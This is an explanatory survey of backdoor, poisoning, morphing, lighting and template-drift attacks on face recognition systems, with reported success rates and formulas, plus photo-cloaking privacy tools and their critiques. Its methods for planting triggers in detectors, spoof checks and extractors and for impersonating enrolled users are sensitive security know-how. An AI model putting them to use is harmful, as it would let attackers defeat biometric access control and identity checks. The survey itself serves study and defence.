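W′ = (I − v vᵀ) · W

I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and subtracting v vᵀ removes the part of every embedding that lies along v. Suppose v is (1, 0, 0) and two photographs of the person have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.64, all of which comes from the first number. Removing that number leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), whose similarity is 0. Other people's embeddings also lose this direction, but it is only one of 512, so the loss usually matters little.

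A second version makes two people match each other. If their embeddings centre on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the attacker removes the direction that separates them, (1, −1, 0). Both points move to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so their similarity rises from 0 to 1. The edit also spreads out the embeddings of each person's photographs. Zehavi and colleagues correct this by stretching the space along the direction the two people now share.

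The tests used FaceNet models trained on two collections of face images. The models' verification thresholds came from LFW or from SLLFW, a harder version of LFW in which the pairs of different people have similar embeddings, so the threshold has to be stricter.

| Training data | Threshold from | One person no longer matches | Two people match |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 97.4% | 94.8% |
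| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 99.5% | 77.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 99.5% | 67.5% |

The stricter threshold again helped dodging and hindered impersonation. Neither threshold was set for a false match rate as low as one in 10,000, so impersonation might succeed less often in a secure system. Accuracy on other people fell by at most 0.19 percentage points. Even with ten dodging backdoors in one model, each for a different celebrity, it fell only from 99.35% to 98.87%, and each backdoor still worked more than 96% of the time.

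The method's clearest weakness is that it changes only the last layer, so a company that replaced that layer with its own would remove the backdoor.

*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changes more of the model by retraining an encoder, a network that has learned general facial features from unlabelled photographs. The backdoor is meant to survive when a company adds its own layers. The trigger is a subtle change to the face, such as a different eyebrow shape or makeup. Some defences add noise to a picture and flag a possible attack if the model's response hardly changes, so FIDA also trains the encoder to make the embeddings of triggered faces shift when there is noise. The attack was tested on classifiers for race, emotion and age, so the results don't show whether the trigger would make a verifier match two different people.

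### Can attackers get to the data or the model?

Attackers rarely have access to a company's training data, and poisoning a modern extractor can also take a lot of images. Le Roux and colleagues trained on the kind of collection behind ArcFace, which has 5.8 million images. At a poison rate of 0.05%, an attacker would have to alter about 2,900 images and put them all under one name. The average person in the collection has 68 images, so a developer who counted the images per person would notice.

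Researchers reply that few developers collect all their own data. Wenger and colleagues note that large technology companies use crowdworkers, and they tested an attacker who supplies only some of the photographs. The attacker supplied the photographs of 10 of the 75 people in the training data and put triggers on a quarter of those photographs. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses as the trigger, 85% with dot stickers and 68% with white tape. But 10 people out of 75 is a far larger share than one crowdworker could contribute to a collection of 85,000 people, and the target was again a closed-set classifier.

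An attacker can more plausibly plant a backdoor through a public model than through training data, because a good feature extractor is expensive to train and many developers start from a public one. Zehavi and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads such a model, edits it and uploads it again as a "fine-tuned" version. Developers routinely retrain only the last layers of public models, so changes there wouldn't look suspicious. The attacker needs no access to the victim's company, and the usual accuracy tests would show almost nothing wrong.

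However, the attacker can't choose who downloads the model. That may not matter if the goal is to avoid recognition by as many systems as possible. But an attacker who wants to enter a particular building has to get the tampered model into that building's system, for example by becoming its supplier or recruiting an insider.

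## What happens when another part of the system carries the backdoor?

An attacker who can't get a tampered feature extractor into a building's system might be able to supply its face detector or spoof check instead. Both are neural networks, and developers often download them or pay others to train them. A backdoor in either leaves the extractor untouched but changes which images reach it, which can be enough to make the system match two different people.

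### Two backdoors in the face detector

In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted two kinds of backdoor in the detector RetinaFace. In a face generation attack, the detector reports a face wherever the trigger appears, even if no face is there. In a landmark shift attack, the detector still finds a real face that carries the trigger, but outputs its landmarks rotated by 30 degrees.

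Both attacks poison the detector's training data, which normally consists of photographs annotated with the correct boxes and landmarks. In a face generation attack, the attacker pastes the trigger somewhere in a photograph and annotates that spot as a face with five evenly spaced landmarks. In a landmark shift attack, the attacker puts the trigger on every real face in a photograph and rotates the annotated landmarks.

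Le Roux and colleagues trained the detectors on WIDER FACE and tested them on photographs of 500 people from CelebA. The trigger was either a small square patch or a wave pattern. The table shows the success rates of the best models that were also hard to notice. Each was trained with 5% of the training photographs poisoned, or about 640.

| Network inside the detector | Face generation: patch | Face generation: wave | Landmark shift: patch | Landmark shift: wave |
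|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 95.5% | 92.3% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| ResNet50 | 96.7% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

The backdoors hardly affected detection in ordinary photographs. Average precision was 97.9% to 98.6%, compared with 98.2% and 98.5% for the clean detectors. The landmark figures are based on a somewhat lenient test. A face counts as a success if its predicted landmarks are closer to the rotated positions than to the real ones, so a shift of just over half the intended distance is enough.

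The landmark shift attack needs more poisoned data than the face generation attack. With 1% of the photographs poisoned, the face generation attack still worked if the trigger was large and opaque enough, but the landmark shift attack failed in every setting except one, where its success rate was 58.1%. The attack can also shift landmarks in ways other than rotation. In another test, the detector learned to swap the left eye and the left corner of the mouth, with a success rate of 78.1%.

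When the alignment step uses the shifted landmarks, it produces a crooked crop. The embedding may then depend more on the distortion than on the person, and two people whose faces are distorted in the same way can match.

Le Roux and colleagues also printed patch triggers on white paper and held them up to a camera. The face generation attack worked consistently, but in the landmark shift attack the landmarks flickered between their real and shifted positions.

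### Backdoors in the spoof check

A backdoored spoof check accepts a printed photograph or a screen as a live person when the trigger is present. The simplest way to plant the backdoor is to add a trigger to pictures of spoofs and change their labels to "live". Le Roux and colleagues did this to 10% of the training data in their study of complete systems. When they tested the two resulting spoof checks on their own, at least 99.9% of spoofs with the trigger passed.

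Anyone who inspects that training data can see printed photographs labelled as live people. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this by keeping the labels correct. The attacker chooses one spoof image as the trigger and uses a neural network to hide its features in photographs of live people, which look almost unchanged. A spoof check trained on these photographs can learn to associate the hidden features with live faces, and then accept the original spoof.

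The tests used two standard video datasets, SiW (165 people) and OULU-NPU (55 people), and two spoof checks, STDN and PatchNet. The table shows the main results. The error rate is the average of the share of live faces rejected and the share of spoofs accepted, with the second share measured on the type of spoof that passes most often.

| Videos | Spoof check | Poison rate | Error before | Error after | Trigger accepted |
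|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW | STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW | PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU | PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43.3% |

STDN's error rate rose by half, which a developer might notice, although Iwamatsu and colleagues describe it as almost unchanged. In a different SiW test of STDN, the trigger's acceptance rate rose only when overall accuracy fell.

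The poison rates are a bigger obstacle. They presumably refer to the photographs of live people, since those are the ones the attack replaces, so an attacker would have to alter at least half of them. Someone with that much control over the data could probably tamper with the model directly. The experiment also used only one trigger picture per collection, so it doesn't show how much the attack's success depends on the picture.

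### Following a trigger through the whole system

A backdoor that works in isolation may fail in a complete system, because the trigger has to survive every other step. Le Roux and colleagues tested this on their 20 systems, backdooring only one model in a system at a time. They studied 15 attacks: four on the detector, four on the spoof check, six on the extractor, and FIBA, from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, which plants a trigger only at enrolment.

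The test images came from 256 people in CelebA-Spoof, a collection of live and spoofed faces, with eight live and eight spoofed pictures of each. Software added the triggers to the whole photograph before detection, so the detector, the cropping and the resizing could all damage them. Le Roux and colleagues then compared about 2.1 million pairs of different people, both with the trigger, and calculated a survival rate:

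survival rate = detection × acceptance by the spoof check × false matches

Each factor covers only the images that passed the previous step. For the face generation attack with an opaque patch, the averages over the 20 systems are:

0.999 × 0.204 × 0.953 = 0.194

The detector almost always reports the patch as a face, and the extractor almost always matches one copy of the patch with another. But the spoof check rejects about four in five patches, which reduces the survival rate to 19.4%.

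The original 2025 version of the study reported such averages. The January 2026 version instead gives a separate table for each system, but the measurements behind this example are unchanged. The newer version also relabels the error rate on ordinary faces from "false match rate" to "false rejection rate". The older label is probably right, because an extractor that had collapsed and matched everyone scores above 99% in that column.

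The separate tables show that 19.4% is not representative of any of the systems. Half of the systems use a spoof check called AENet and the other half use one built on MobileNetV2, and the two respond very differently. The next table gives the range of survival rates in each half, for opaque patches and glasses and for waves at 30% opacity. The extractor rows show attacks with changed labels.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | Systems with AENet | Systems with MobileNetV2 |
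|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (face generation) | Patch | 32% to 43% | 2% to 4% |
| Detector (face generation) | Wave | 68% to 72% | 73% to 84% |
| Detector (landmark shift) | Patch | 11% to 32% | Below 1% |
| Detector (landmark shift) | Wave | 82% to 94% | 1% to 2% |
| Spoof check | Patch | 0% to 5% | 0% to 9% |
| Spoof check | Glasses | 20% to 68% | 15% to 54% |
| Spoof check | Wave | 19% to 92% | 19% to 85% |
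| Extractor | Patch | 18% to 20% | 20% to 21% |
| Extractor | Wave | 36% to 78% | 35% to 69% |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to hijack a face recognition system. The table supports this for some combinations, but the landmark shift attack with a wave, which has the highest survival rate, almost never worked against the other spoof check. An attacker who supplies a detector without knowing which spoof check the customer uses can't rely on this attack.

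The survival rate also includes detection and the spoof check only once, although two people have to pass them, one when enrolling and the other when logging in. If each person had one independent try, the 19.4% in the example would fall to about 4%. Repeated tries would raise it.

### Patches, waves and a missing comparison

The spoof checks weren't trained to recognise triggers, but they reject most faces with a patch. In one group of systems, AENet accepted 96% of ordinary live faces but only about 20% of the same faces with a small patch. The patch is a block of random coloured pixels with sharp edges. Spoof checks learn to detect the edges and textures of paper and screens, so the patch probably makes a live face look fake.

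A wave pattern has no edges and leaves the skin partly visible, and AENet accepted 79% of faces with one. But Le Roux and colleagues tested waves only in digital images, and a wave would be hard to wear. It has to cover the whole face evenly and stay in place as the head moves, which would take a projector, a full mask or elaborate makeup, and any of these could itself trigger the spoof check.

The backdoors may also contribute less to the high survival rates for waves than it appears. In some of the study's systems, only the spoof check has a backdoor, so a clean extractor processes the faces with triggers. The table compares how often clean and backdoored extractors matched different people in systems with AENet and the smaller of the two detectors.

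| Extractor | Patch: clean | Patch: backdoored | Wave: clean | Wave: backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 2.9% | 97.8% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| ResNet50 | 1.3% | 97.2% | 64.7% | 95.6% |
| IRSE50 | 0.5% | 95.6% | 21.0% | 48.0% |

The comparison is rough because the clean extractors processed spoofed faces, the backdoored ones processed live faces, and the two patches differ slightly. Even so, the backdoor clearly causes the matches made with the patch. With the wave, even a clean MobileFaceNet matches most pairs, presumably because the pattern overwhelms the differences between the faces. FIBA needs no tampered model, and its survival rate of 22% to 26% was slightly higher than the extractor backdoor's rate with a patch.

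For a backdoored spoof check, on the other hand, the survival rate may understate the danger. With a patch, the rate is below 10% because a clean extractor can still tell different people apart. But an attacker who can get a spoof past the check can hold up a photograph of the victim with the patch on it, which the extractor should correctly match to the victim's stored reference. The share of spoofs that pass the check is therefore more relevant. In one system with AENet, the patch raised this share from 19% to 43%, and with MobileNetV2 in place of AENet, from 15% to about 74%.

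Success in isolation predicted these results poorly. One trigger, which Le Roux and colleagues optimised to activate a particular unit in the network, got spoofs past both backdoored spoof checks every time when the checks were tested in isolation. In the same AENet system, only 7% of spoofs with this trigger passed, about as many as without it. Alignment probably damages the optimised pattern.

### Why the attacker needs an insider

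Most of these attacks work only if someone has already enrolled with the trigger. With a backdoored extractor, faces with the trigger match each other but not the stored references of ordinary users, so an insider, such as an employee, has to enrol while wearing the trigger. The system then records the insider's name whenever someone else uses it.

The landmark shift attack needs an insider for a similar reason. A distorted face matches other faces with the same distortion but not a normal face. In a face generation attack, the system enrols the printed pattern itself. Anyone who shows that pattern can then pass verification, whatever their own face looks like, as long as the system chooses the pattern over any real face in the picture. If the system uses the largest face, the pattern has to appear larger than the attacker's head.

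A master-face backdoor would remove the need for an insider by making the trigger match people who enrolled normally. Guo and colleagues achieved this only with a verifier whose comparison step was itself a trained network. Le Roux and colleagues tried it on extractors that use cosine similarity, with training that minimised:

L = L_face + λ · (average of ‖eᵢ − pⱼ‖² over all pairs)

L_face is the normal training loss, eᵢ is the embedding of an ordinary face, pⱼ is the embedding of a face with the trigger, and λ sets how strongly training pulls the two together. The best direction for p is the average of all the ordinary faces' embeddings, so the same geometric limit applies as for master faces. If 512 people's embeddings were all at right angles to each other, p would have a similarity of only 1/√512, or about 0.04, to each.

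The network could also reduce the extra term by moving ordinary faces closer together, but that would make it confuse real people with each other. This fits the finding that master-face backdoors worked best in the extractors that had learned their normal task worst. In a second version, Le Roux and colleagues gave the faces with triggers random names. This pulls p towards everyone and fails for much the same reason.

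### Paper patterns and sticky notes

Le Roux and colleagues also tried two attacks on complete systems using a webcam. In the face generation attack, which used a printed trigger, the survival rate was above 95% when the insider and the attacker managed to enrol and log in with the same pattern. They computed no rate for the landmark shift attack because the landmarks kept flickering.

For the extractor, the researchers used a beige sticky note as the trigger. They photographed a hand-held note 20 times from different angles, cut the note out of each photo, and added the cut-outs to training faces with random variations, a form of expectation over transformation. The attack always succeeded in digital tests. They then photographed 10 people holding the note in nine sessions over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs per day.

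The survival rate was about 70% for pictures taken on the same day but only about 20% for pictures taken on different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changed conditions such as lighting. The backdoor responds to clean edges and a large beige area, and different lighting changes how the beige appears in the picture. The attack also failed when a hand covered two sides of the note, when someone drew on it, or when squeezing it made the lighting uneven.

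The figure for different days is more realistic, because an insider would normally enrol well before the attacker arrives. Even 20% could be enough at an unattended door that allows several tries, though someone who fails because of the light may keep failing until it changes. Neither figure is precise, because the test covered only ten people and the conditions in one room.

### Proposed countermeasures

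Le Roux and colleagues recommend checking a face detector against a second, independently trained one, such as the detector in the Dlib library. The second detector is unlikely to have the same backdoor, so it should find no face where the first has generated one, and should place the landmarks correctly where the first has shifted them. They do not report testing this. Detectors without backdoors will also disagree on small or partly covered faces, so an operator would have to decide how to handle disagreements.

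They also suggest simple geometric rules, such as requiring the eyes to be above the nose and the corners of the mouth below it. Such a rule would catch the detector that swaps an eye with a corner of the mouth. It would probably miss the 30-degree rotation, because the eyes in a typical face would still be above the nose.

A face quality check, which some systems use to reject blurred or badly posed pictures, offers little protection. In one test, it accepted between 70% and 90% of faces with a trigger. The survival rate for a patch was 51.3% with the quality check and 19.8% without it. An extra filter can't let more images through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

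For extractors, Le Roux and colleagues advise developers to train on many people and limit the number of images per person. Their patch backdoor failed at a poison rate of 0.01%, or about 580 images, so a limit of 500 images per person would keep an attacker who uses only one name below that level.

They also tested a defence called early identity pruning. An extractor usually learns a trigger faster than it learns real faces, because a fixed pattern is simpler than a person seen in different poses and lighting. After every 500 batches of images, the defence therefore removes from the training data the person the network recognises most accurately, until it has removed ten. (The published pseudocode selects the person recognised least accurately, which is evidently a mistake.) In all five extractor architectures, the attack's success rate fell to zero within 3,000 batches. The defence also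 removes the photographs of at least nine innocent people out of 85,000, but accuracy was about the same as after normal training.

The 5% poison rate of the main extractor experiments would be the easiest test for the defence. At that rate, the target name would have about 291,000 images, or 51 in each batch of 1,024, so the network would learn it first in any case. A rate of 0.05%, at which the attack still works, would be a harder test.

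An attacker could also spread the poisoned images over many names, which would get around both the limit per person and the pruning. The failed master-face experiments included extractors trained this way. Tested on their own, these extractors matched different people with the same trigger at least 95.5% of the time. But in complete systems, the patch version worked no better than chance with the four extractors that had trained properly, so it is unclear how much of a threat this is.

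Only the person who trains the model can use early identity pruning, because a company that downloads a finished extractor has no training data to prune.

### Backdoors that make faces disappear

The study of complete systems covers only impersonation, not attackers who want a backdoored detector to miss their face. BadDet, a 2022 study cited by Le Roux and colleagues, used a trigger to make general object detectors overlook objects. In principle, an attacker could adapt this method by adding a trigger to faces in the training photographs and deleting the annotations for those faces.

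Such a backdoor would avoid most of the obstacles that lowered the survival rates. The attacker would need no insider, and the trigger would have to work on only one model, because if the detector finds no face, the image never reaches the spoof check or the extractor. A second detector would still be a reasonable defence, since it should find the face that the backdoored one misses.

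## Can an attack work through the stored reference photographs?

A system can match the wrong person if its stored reference is corrupt, even when all its networks work correctly. Most of the backdoors described so far relied partly on a corrupt reference, because an insider had to enrol with the trigger. An attacker can also corrupt the reference without changing any model, by submitting a blended photograph, disguising the person who enrols, tampering with the light in the room, or slowly shifting a template that updates itself. People who want to avoid recognition exploit the same weakness when they alter the photographs that a face search company will later collect.

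### Two people in one photograph

Face morphing blends two people's faces into one picture that matches both. Identity documents are the obvious target, because many countries let applicants supply their own passport photograph. An accomplice applies with a morph of their own face and the attacker's. If the official accepts it as a fair likeness of the accomplice, the attacker can travel on a genuine passport. The spoof check at the border doesn't catch this, because the attacker shows their own bare face.

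*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes two ways to make a morph. The attacker can blend the two images directly, or use a generative network to produce a face whose embedding is close to both people's. Both methods rely on the same geometry as master faces. The point halfway between two embeddings at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to each, well above the 0.54 that one ArcFace model requires at a false match rate of one in a million. A real morph won't be exactly halfway, but the margin is wide enough that a strict threshold may not stop it.

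The margin shrinks as more people share the picture, because the best similarity to each person falls to 0.58 with three people and 0.32 with ten. This fits the results of UniID, a 2024 attack that enrols a specially disguised face for several attackers to match. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* reports that UniID's success rate falls almost to zero with ten attackers.

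### A pattern that anyone can wear

FIBA, the enrolment attack from the same work, avoids this limit because everyone wears the same pattern. An insider enrols with a printed patch around the eyes, and anyone who later wears a copy can log in as the insider. A student could upload a disguised photograph to a university's system, for example, and then sell the pattern. The attacker has to solve this problem:

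find the p that maximises E[s(xᵢ ⊕ p, v ⊕ p)]

Here v is the insider's photograph, xᵢ is a photograph of somebody else, ⊕ p means "wearing the patch p", s is the similarity between the two images, and E is the average over many people. For an ordinary impersonation patch, the formula would have v in place of v ⊕ p, so the patch would have to make every wearer resemble one natural face. In FIBA both images include the patch, so it only has to cover the features that distinguish people and replace them with features that all its wearers share.

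FIBA's developers chose the eyes after covering different parts of the face in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Covering the eyes and nose made the features the extractor produced for the two people much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect.

They then made patches on a small surrogate model, MobileFace, and tested them on five other open models at a similarity threshold of 0.35. Patches made with high-quality portraits from CelebA succeeded in 92% to almost 100% of cases, and patches made with LFW photographs succeeded in 52% to 86%. An ordinary impersonation patch, made with CelebA portraits on the same surrogate, succeeded in 0.2% to 85% of cases.

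Results on commercial services varied more. The table compares digital tests on 500 photographs with a physical test, in which five volunteers enrolled with printed patches and five others tried to log in as each of them.

| Service | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 8% |

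The developers also tested three complete devices, from SenseTime, Hikvision and MoreDian, each with its own spoof check. Attackers could adjust the patch and try up to three times. They succeeded in 13 of 25 cases on the SenseTime device, all 25 on the Hikvision device and 5 of 25 on the MoreDian device. (The published rate for the SenseTime device is 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) When the attackers also wore an ordinary face mask, they succeeded every time on all three devices. Nobody tried a face mask without the patch, so it's unclear how much of that success came from the patch and how much from hiding most of the face.

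Without face masks, two of the three devices were easier to fool than the complete systems that Le Roux and colleagues built, where FIBA's survival rate was 22% to 26%. The third was about as hard to fool. The patch's success rate against ArcSoft stayed above 95% in dim and bright light, whereas changes in lighting had made the sticky note fail in Le Roux and colleagues' tests. It also stayed above 85% with the camera up to 20 degrees to one side. But ArcSoft was one of the two most vulnerable services, so the patch might work less well against the others under these conditions.

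FIBA works only if nobody is watching, because staff would notice a patch over someone's eyes. In a survey by its developers, most of the 73 people who had used face recognition said they were rarely supervised when enrolling or logging in. The developers also tried an automatic defence, retraining an extractor to tell people apart even when the same disturbance covered all their faces. Patched faces became less similar at first, but then accuracy on ordinary faces fell and the patched faces became more alike again.

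### Coloured light at registration

An attacker without an insider's help can instead corrupt an honest person's enrolment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) used lamps to do this in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*. The victim registers in a room where the attacker controls the lighting, and sees nothing unusual. The attacker later shines the same light on their own face and logs in as the victim.

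The attack works because phone cameras and webcams read their sensors one line at a time. If a lamp switches on and off during the reading, some lines come out brighter than others and the picture has stripes. People see steady light when a lamp flickers faster than about 70 times per second, but a camera still records the flicker. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the camera reads 75,000 lines per second and the lamp flickers about 345 times per second, so the stripes repeat every 75,000 / 345 ≈ 217 lines. Red, green and blue lamps that flicker at different rates produce coloured stripes.

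Li and colleagues chose the flicker rates with an evolutionary search, which tries many settings and derives new ones from the most successful. It used pairs of LFW photographs and needed only SphereFace's accept-or-reject decisions and a check that a detector could still find the striped face. The table shows how often an attacker matched the victim within three tries when software added the stripes to both pictures. The thresholds gave a false match rate of one in 1,000 on ordinary photographs.

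| System | Single-colour stripes | Coloured stripes | Victim still accepted in ordinary light (coloured stripes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 34.1% | 81.7% | 91.7% |
| Baidu | 16.8% | 88.1% | 92.3% |
| Clarify | 65.3% | 85.2% | 84.4% |

Real lamps were much less effective. Li and colleagues paired five volunteers in all ten possible ways and photographed them with two phones, with the lamp about half a metre away. The attacker matched the victim in 10% to 40% of pairs, depending on the phone and the recognition system. In one setup the rate was 20% with the lamp a metre away and zero at a metre and a half, so the attacker needs a strong lamp close to the camera on both occasions. Li and colleagues suggest that real lamps did worse because automatic exposure changed the stripes from picture to picture and the coloured bands fell in different places than in the simulation.

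An operator can't simply reject striped pictures, because ordinary fluorescent lamps also cause stripes in pictures from some cameras. Software that removes the stripes reduced the success rate of the coloured version of the attack, but only to 52.8%.

### Templates that update themselves

Beards, glasses and age change how a face looks, so some systems adjust the stored template after each successful login. This spares people from enrolling again, but it lets anyone the system accepts influence the template. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) presents an attack that exploits this.

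Suppose that Anna's template is (1, 0), that the attacker's face gives (0, 1), and that the threshold is 0.70. After each login, the system moves the template halfway towards the accepted embedding and scales the result back to length 1. The attacker's own face has a similarity of 0 to the template, so the system rejects it. The attacker instead submits altered faces whose embeddings lie between the two:

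| Submitted embedding | Similarity to the template | New template | Attacker's similarity | Anna's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.77, 0.64) | 0.77 | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| (0.50, 0.87) | 0.77 | (0.77, 0.64) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| (0.64, 0.77) | 0.98 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The second submission would have failed at the start, when its similarity to the template was only 0.50. It passes because the first one has moved the template. After three submissions the attacker can log in without a disguise. Anna can still log in too, so she has no reason to suspect anything. If the attacker pushed the template much further, the system would start rejecting Anna, which might reveal the attack.

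A system that gives each login less weight forces the attacker to take more steps. Anna's own logins also undo some of the damage. If she logged in after the second submission, the template would move back from (0.77, 0.64) to (0.94, 0.34).

Lovisotto and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows neither the victim's template nor the decision boundary and can reach the system only through its camera. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten injected samples when the attacker knew the network, and in about 15% of cases when the attacker had to use a surrogate network.

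The attack can be detected because each malicious update moves the template in roughly the same direction, from the victim towards the attacker, while ordinary changes in pose and light tend to move it in different directions. A detector based on this difference caught over 99% of attacks after two injections. Its equal error rate was between 7% and 14%, because some genuine changes, such as a growing beard, also continue in one direction. An operator could limit the inconvenience from false alarms by discarding a suspicious update while still letting the person in.

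### Altering photographs before posting them

In privacy research, the attacker is the person in the photograph, and the adversary is whoever runs the recognition software. These attackers change only the pictures they post. They don't hide from the detector or wear camouflage, as some people do, and the software can still find their faces.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, proposed adding a faint "cloak" to every photograph before posting it. They had in mind companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web. If such a company stored cloaked pictures as its references for a person, an unaltered picture from a street camera should no longer match them. To compute the cloak δ for a photograph x, Fawkes chooses a photograph x_T of a very different person and solves:

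minimise over δ: D(x + δ, x_T) + λ · max(0, |δ| − ρ)

D is again the distance between embeddings, |δ| measures how visible the change is, and ρ is the visibility allowed. The second term is zero until the change exceeds ρ, and λ sets its weight after that. Shan and colleagues could have moved the embedding as far as possible from the original in any direction, but a company could filter out such an extreme embedding as an anomaly.

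*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020) considers a social media platform that already has tagged photographs of the user. It alters a new photograph before upload so that its average distance from the tagged ones is as large as possible. Face-Off calculates the change using surrogate models, because testing the photograph on the platform's own software could mean handing over the original. It then multiplies the change by a constant greater than 1, which makes the change more visible but helps it transfer to unseen models.

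Fawkes alters the pictures the system stores, while Face-Off alters the picture being looked up. The mathematics is much the same, since the similarity between two pictures doesn't depend on which is the reference. In practice, they differ in how many pictures a person has to alter. Suppose a company holds 50 cloaked photographs of Anna and one that a friend posted unaltered. A street camera picture might have a similarity of 0.1 to each cloaked photograph and 0.8 to the friend's, so a search for the closest match still finds Anna. With Face-Off, the number of clean references matters much less, because the altered picture has a low similarity to all of them. But Face-Off protects only the altered picture, so Anna would have to alter every later upload as well.

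Both methods worked against the commercial services of their time. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one researcher to each of three services, then tested each service with 32 unaltered ones. The table shows the share of unaltered photographs that each service failed to recognise. "Robust" cloaks are made with an extractor trained to react less to small changes, which makes the cloaks transfer better.

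| Service | No cloak | Normal cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 100% rates for robust cloaks come from tests on photographs of one person. In Shan and colleagues' laboratory tests, protection was 68% when the system had two names to choose from and over 99% when it had more than six, because a system with more names is more likely to include someone who resembles the user's real face more closely than the user's cloaked pictures do.

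Face-Off fooled the same three services, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues saw no sign over two years that the companies had added defences. They also surveyed 423 people about the altered pictures, and those who cared more about privacy were willing to accept more visible changes.

### Does the protection expire?

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) raise the main objection to cloaking in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A person can't change a photograph after a company has copied it, but the company can replace its model whenever a better one appears. A cloak therefore has to work against every later model the company might use for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, which may be decades.

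A user can't fix this by switching to a stronger cloak. Once the company has a model that resists the old cloaks, it can keep the old photographs as references and ignore everything posted since. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on a model that the updated version of Fawkes fooled every time. When half of a user's photographs carried the original cloak and half the updated one, the model failed to recognise the user only 6% of the time. They conclude that there can be no arms race, because users can't improve the cloaks on photographs the company already has.

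The main experiments used photographs of 530 celebrities and cloaked all of one person's reference pictures at a time. The recogniser gave each new photograph the name of the person in the closest-matching reference picture. Against an older extractor trained on CASIA-WebFace, Fawkes and LowKey (another tool for protecting photographs) raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

A company that knows about the cloaking tools can train its system to resist them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the public tools to cloak photographs of half the celebrities, then trained the extractor to give the original and cloaked versions similar embeddings. After this training, the error rate was no higher for people who used a cloak than for anyone else. A separate network detected cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so using a cloak could draw attention.

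A company that knows nothing about the tools can defeat them by waiting for newer extractors. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one of the extractors tested, the one it was built on. The updated version, from April 2021, worked on several older extractors but failed against MagFace. LowKey, from January 2021, worked on MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces.

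The dates weaken this evidence slightly. MagFace came out a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so these failures show poor transfer to different models rather than to future ones. A test on object recognition measured the effect of time more directly. Altered pictures that fooled leading models from 2015 also fooled other models from that period, but had almost no effect on much later models.

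Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that one unaltered reference photograph could remove much of the protection. Shan and colleagues had reported protection above 80% even when half the reference photographs were unaltered, provided the user also created a fake second identity. The type of recogniser probably explains part of the difference. Shan and colleagues trained a classifier on all the pictures together, while a nearest-match search can succeed with one unaltered reference. Most adults already have old, unaltered photographs online, and a company could use only pictures that predate the first cloaking tools.

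Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that evasion is different because someone who alters their appearance at a camera can adapt to the model in use. This advantage applies only partly to Face-Off, because an altered upload may escape tagging today, but the platform keeps the file and can run a better model on it later.

### Replies and recent tests

The developers of Fawkes disagreed more about its future than about its limits. Ben Zhao, who helped develop it, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that there might be short-term countermeasures but that such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. Emily Wenger, another developer, told the student newspaper Chicago Maroon that media coverage had inflated people's expectations. In the same article, Florian Tramèr, who worked on the 2021 critique, warned of a "false sense of security". People who trust the cloak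 might post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues want laws that restrict face recognition instead. One of the Fawkes researchers defended giving people a tool in the meantime. "Let's give people some power that they didn't have before," she said in an MIT Technology Review article that UChicago CS republished. Her argument is reasonable for a tool that blocks some systems for a while, provided its users understand that the protection may end.

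*Protego* (2025), which describes a newer protection method, concedes that retraining on protected photographs might weaken the protection, but argues that a large search engine couldn't label enough of them by hand. This argument doesn't address the 2021 experiment, where the company itself cloaked a public collection of photographs that already had names. It would be stronger for a tool that the company couldn't run, or one that used a secret setting for each user so that training against one person's cloak didn't help against another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe designing such a tool as an open problem, and the company could still defeat it by waiting for a better model.

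Recent tests mostly involve weaker opponents. *Protego* kept working after blurring, compression and resizing. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) considers an adversary with "advanced knowledge", but tests that case only with common smoothing filters, which reduced protection only slightly. Surviving a filter is useful because platforms compress and resize pictures, but it is little evidence that the protection would withstand an opponent who retrains their model.

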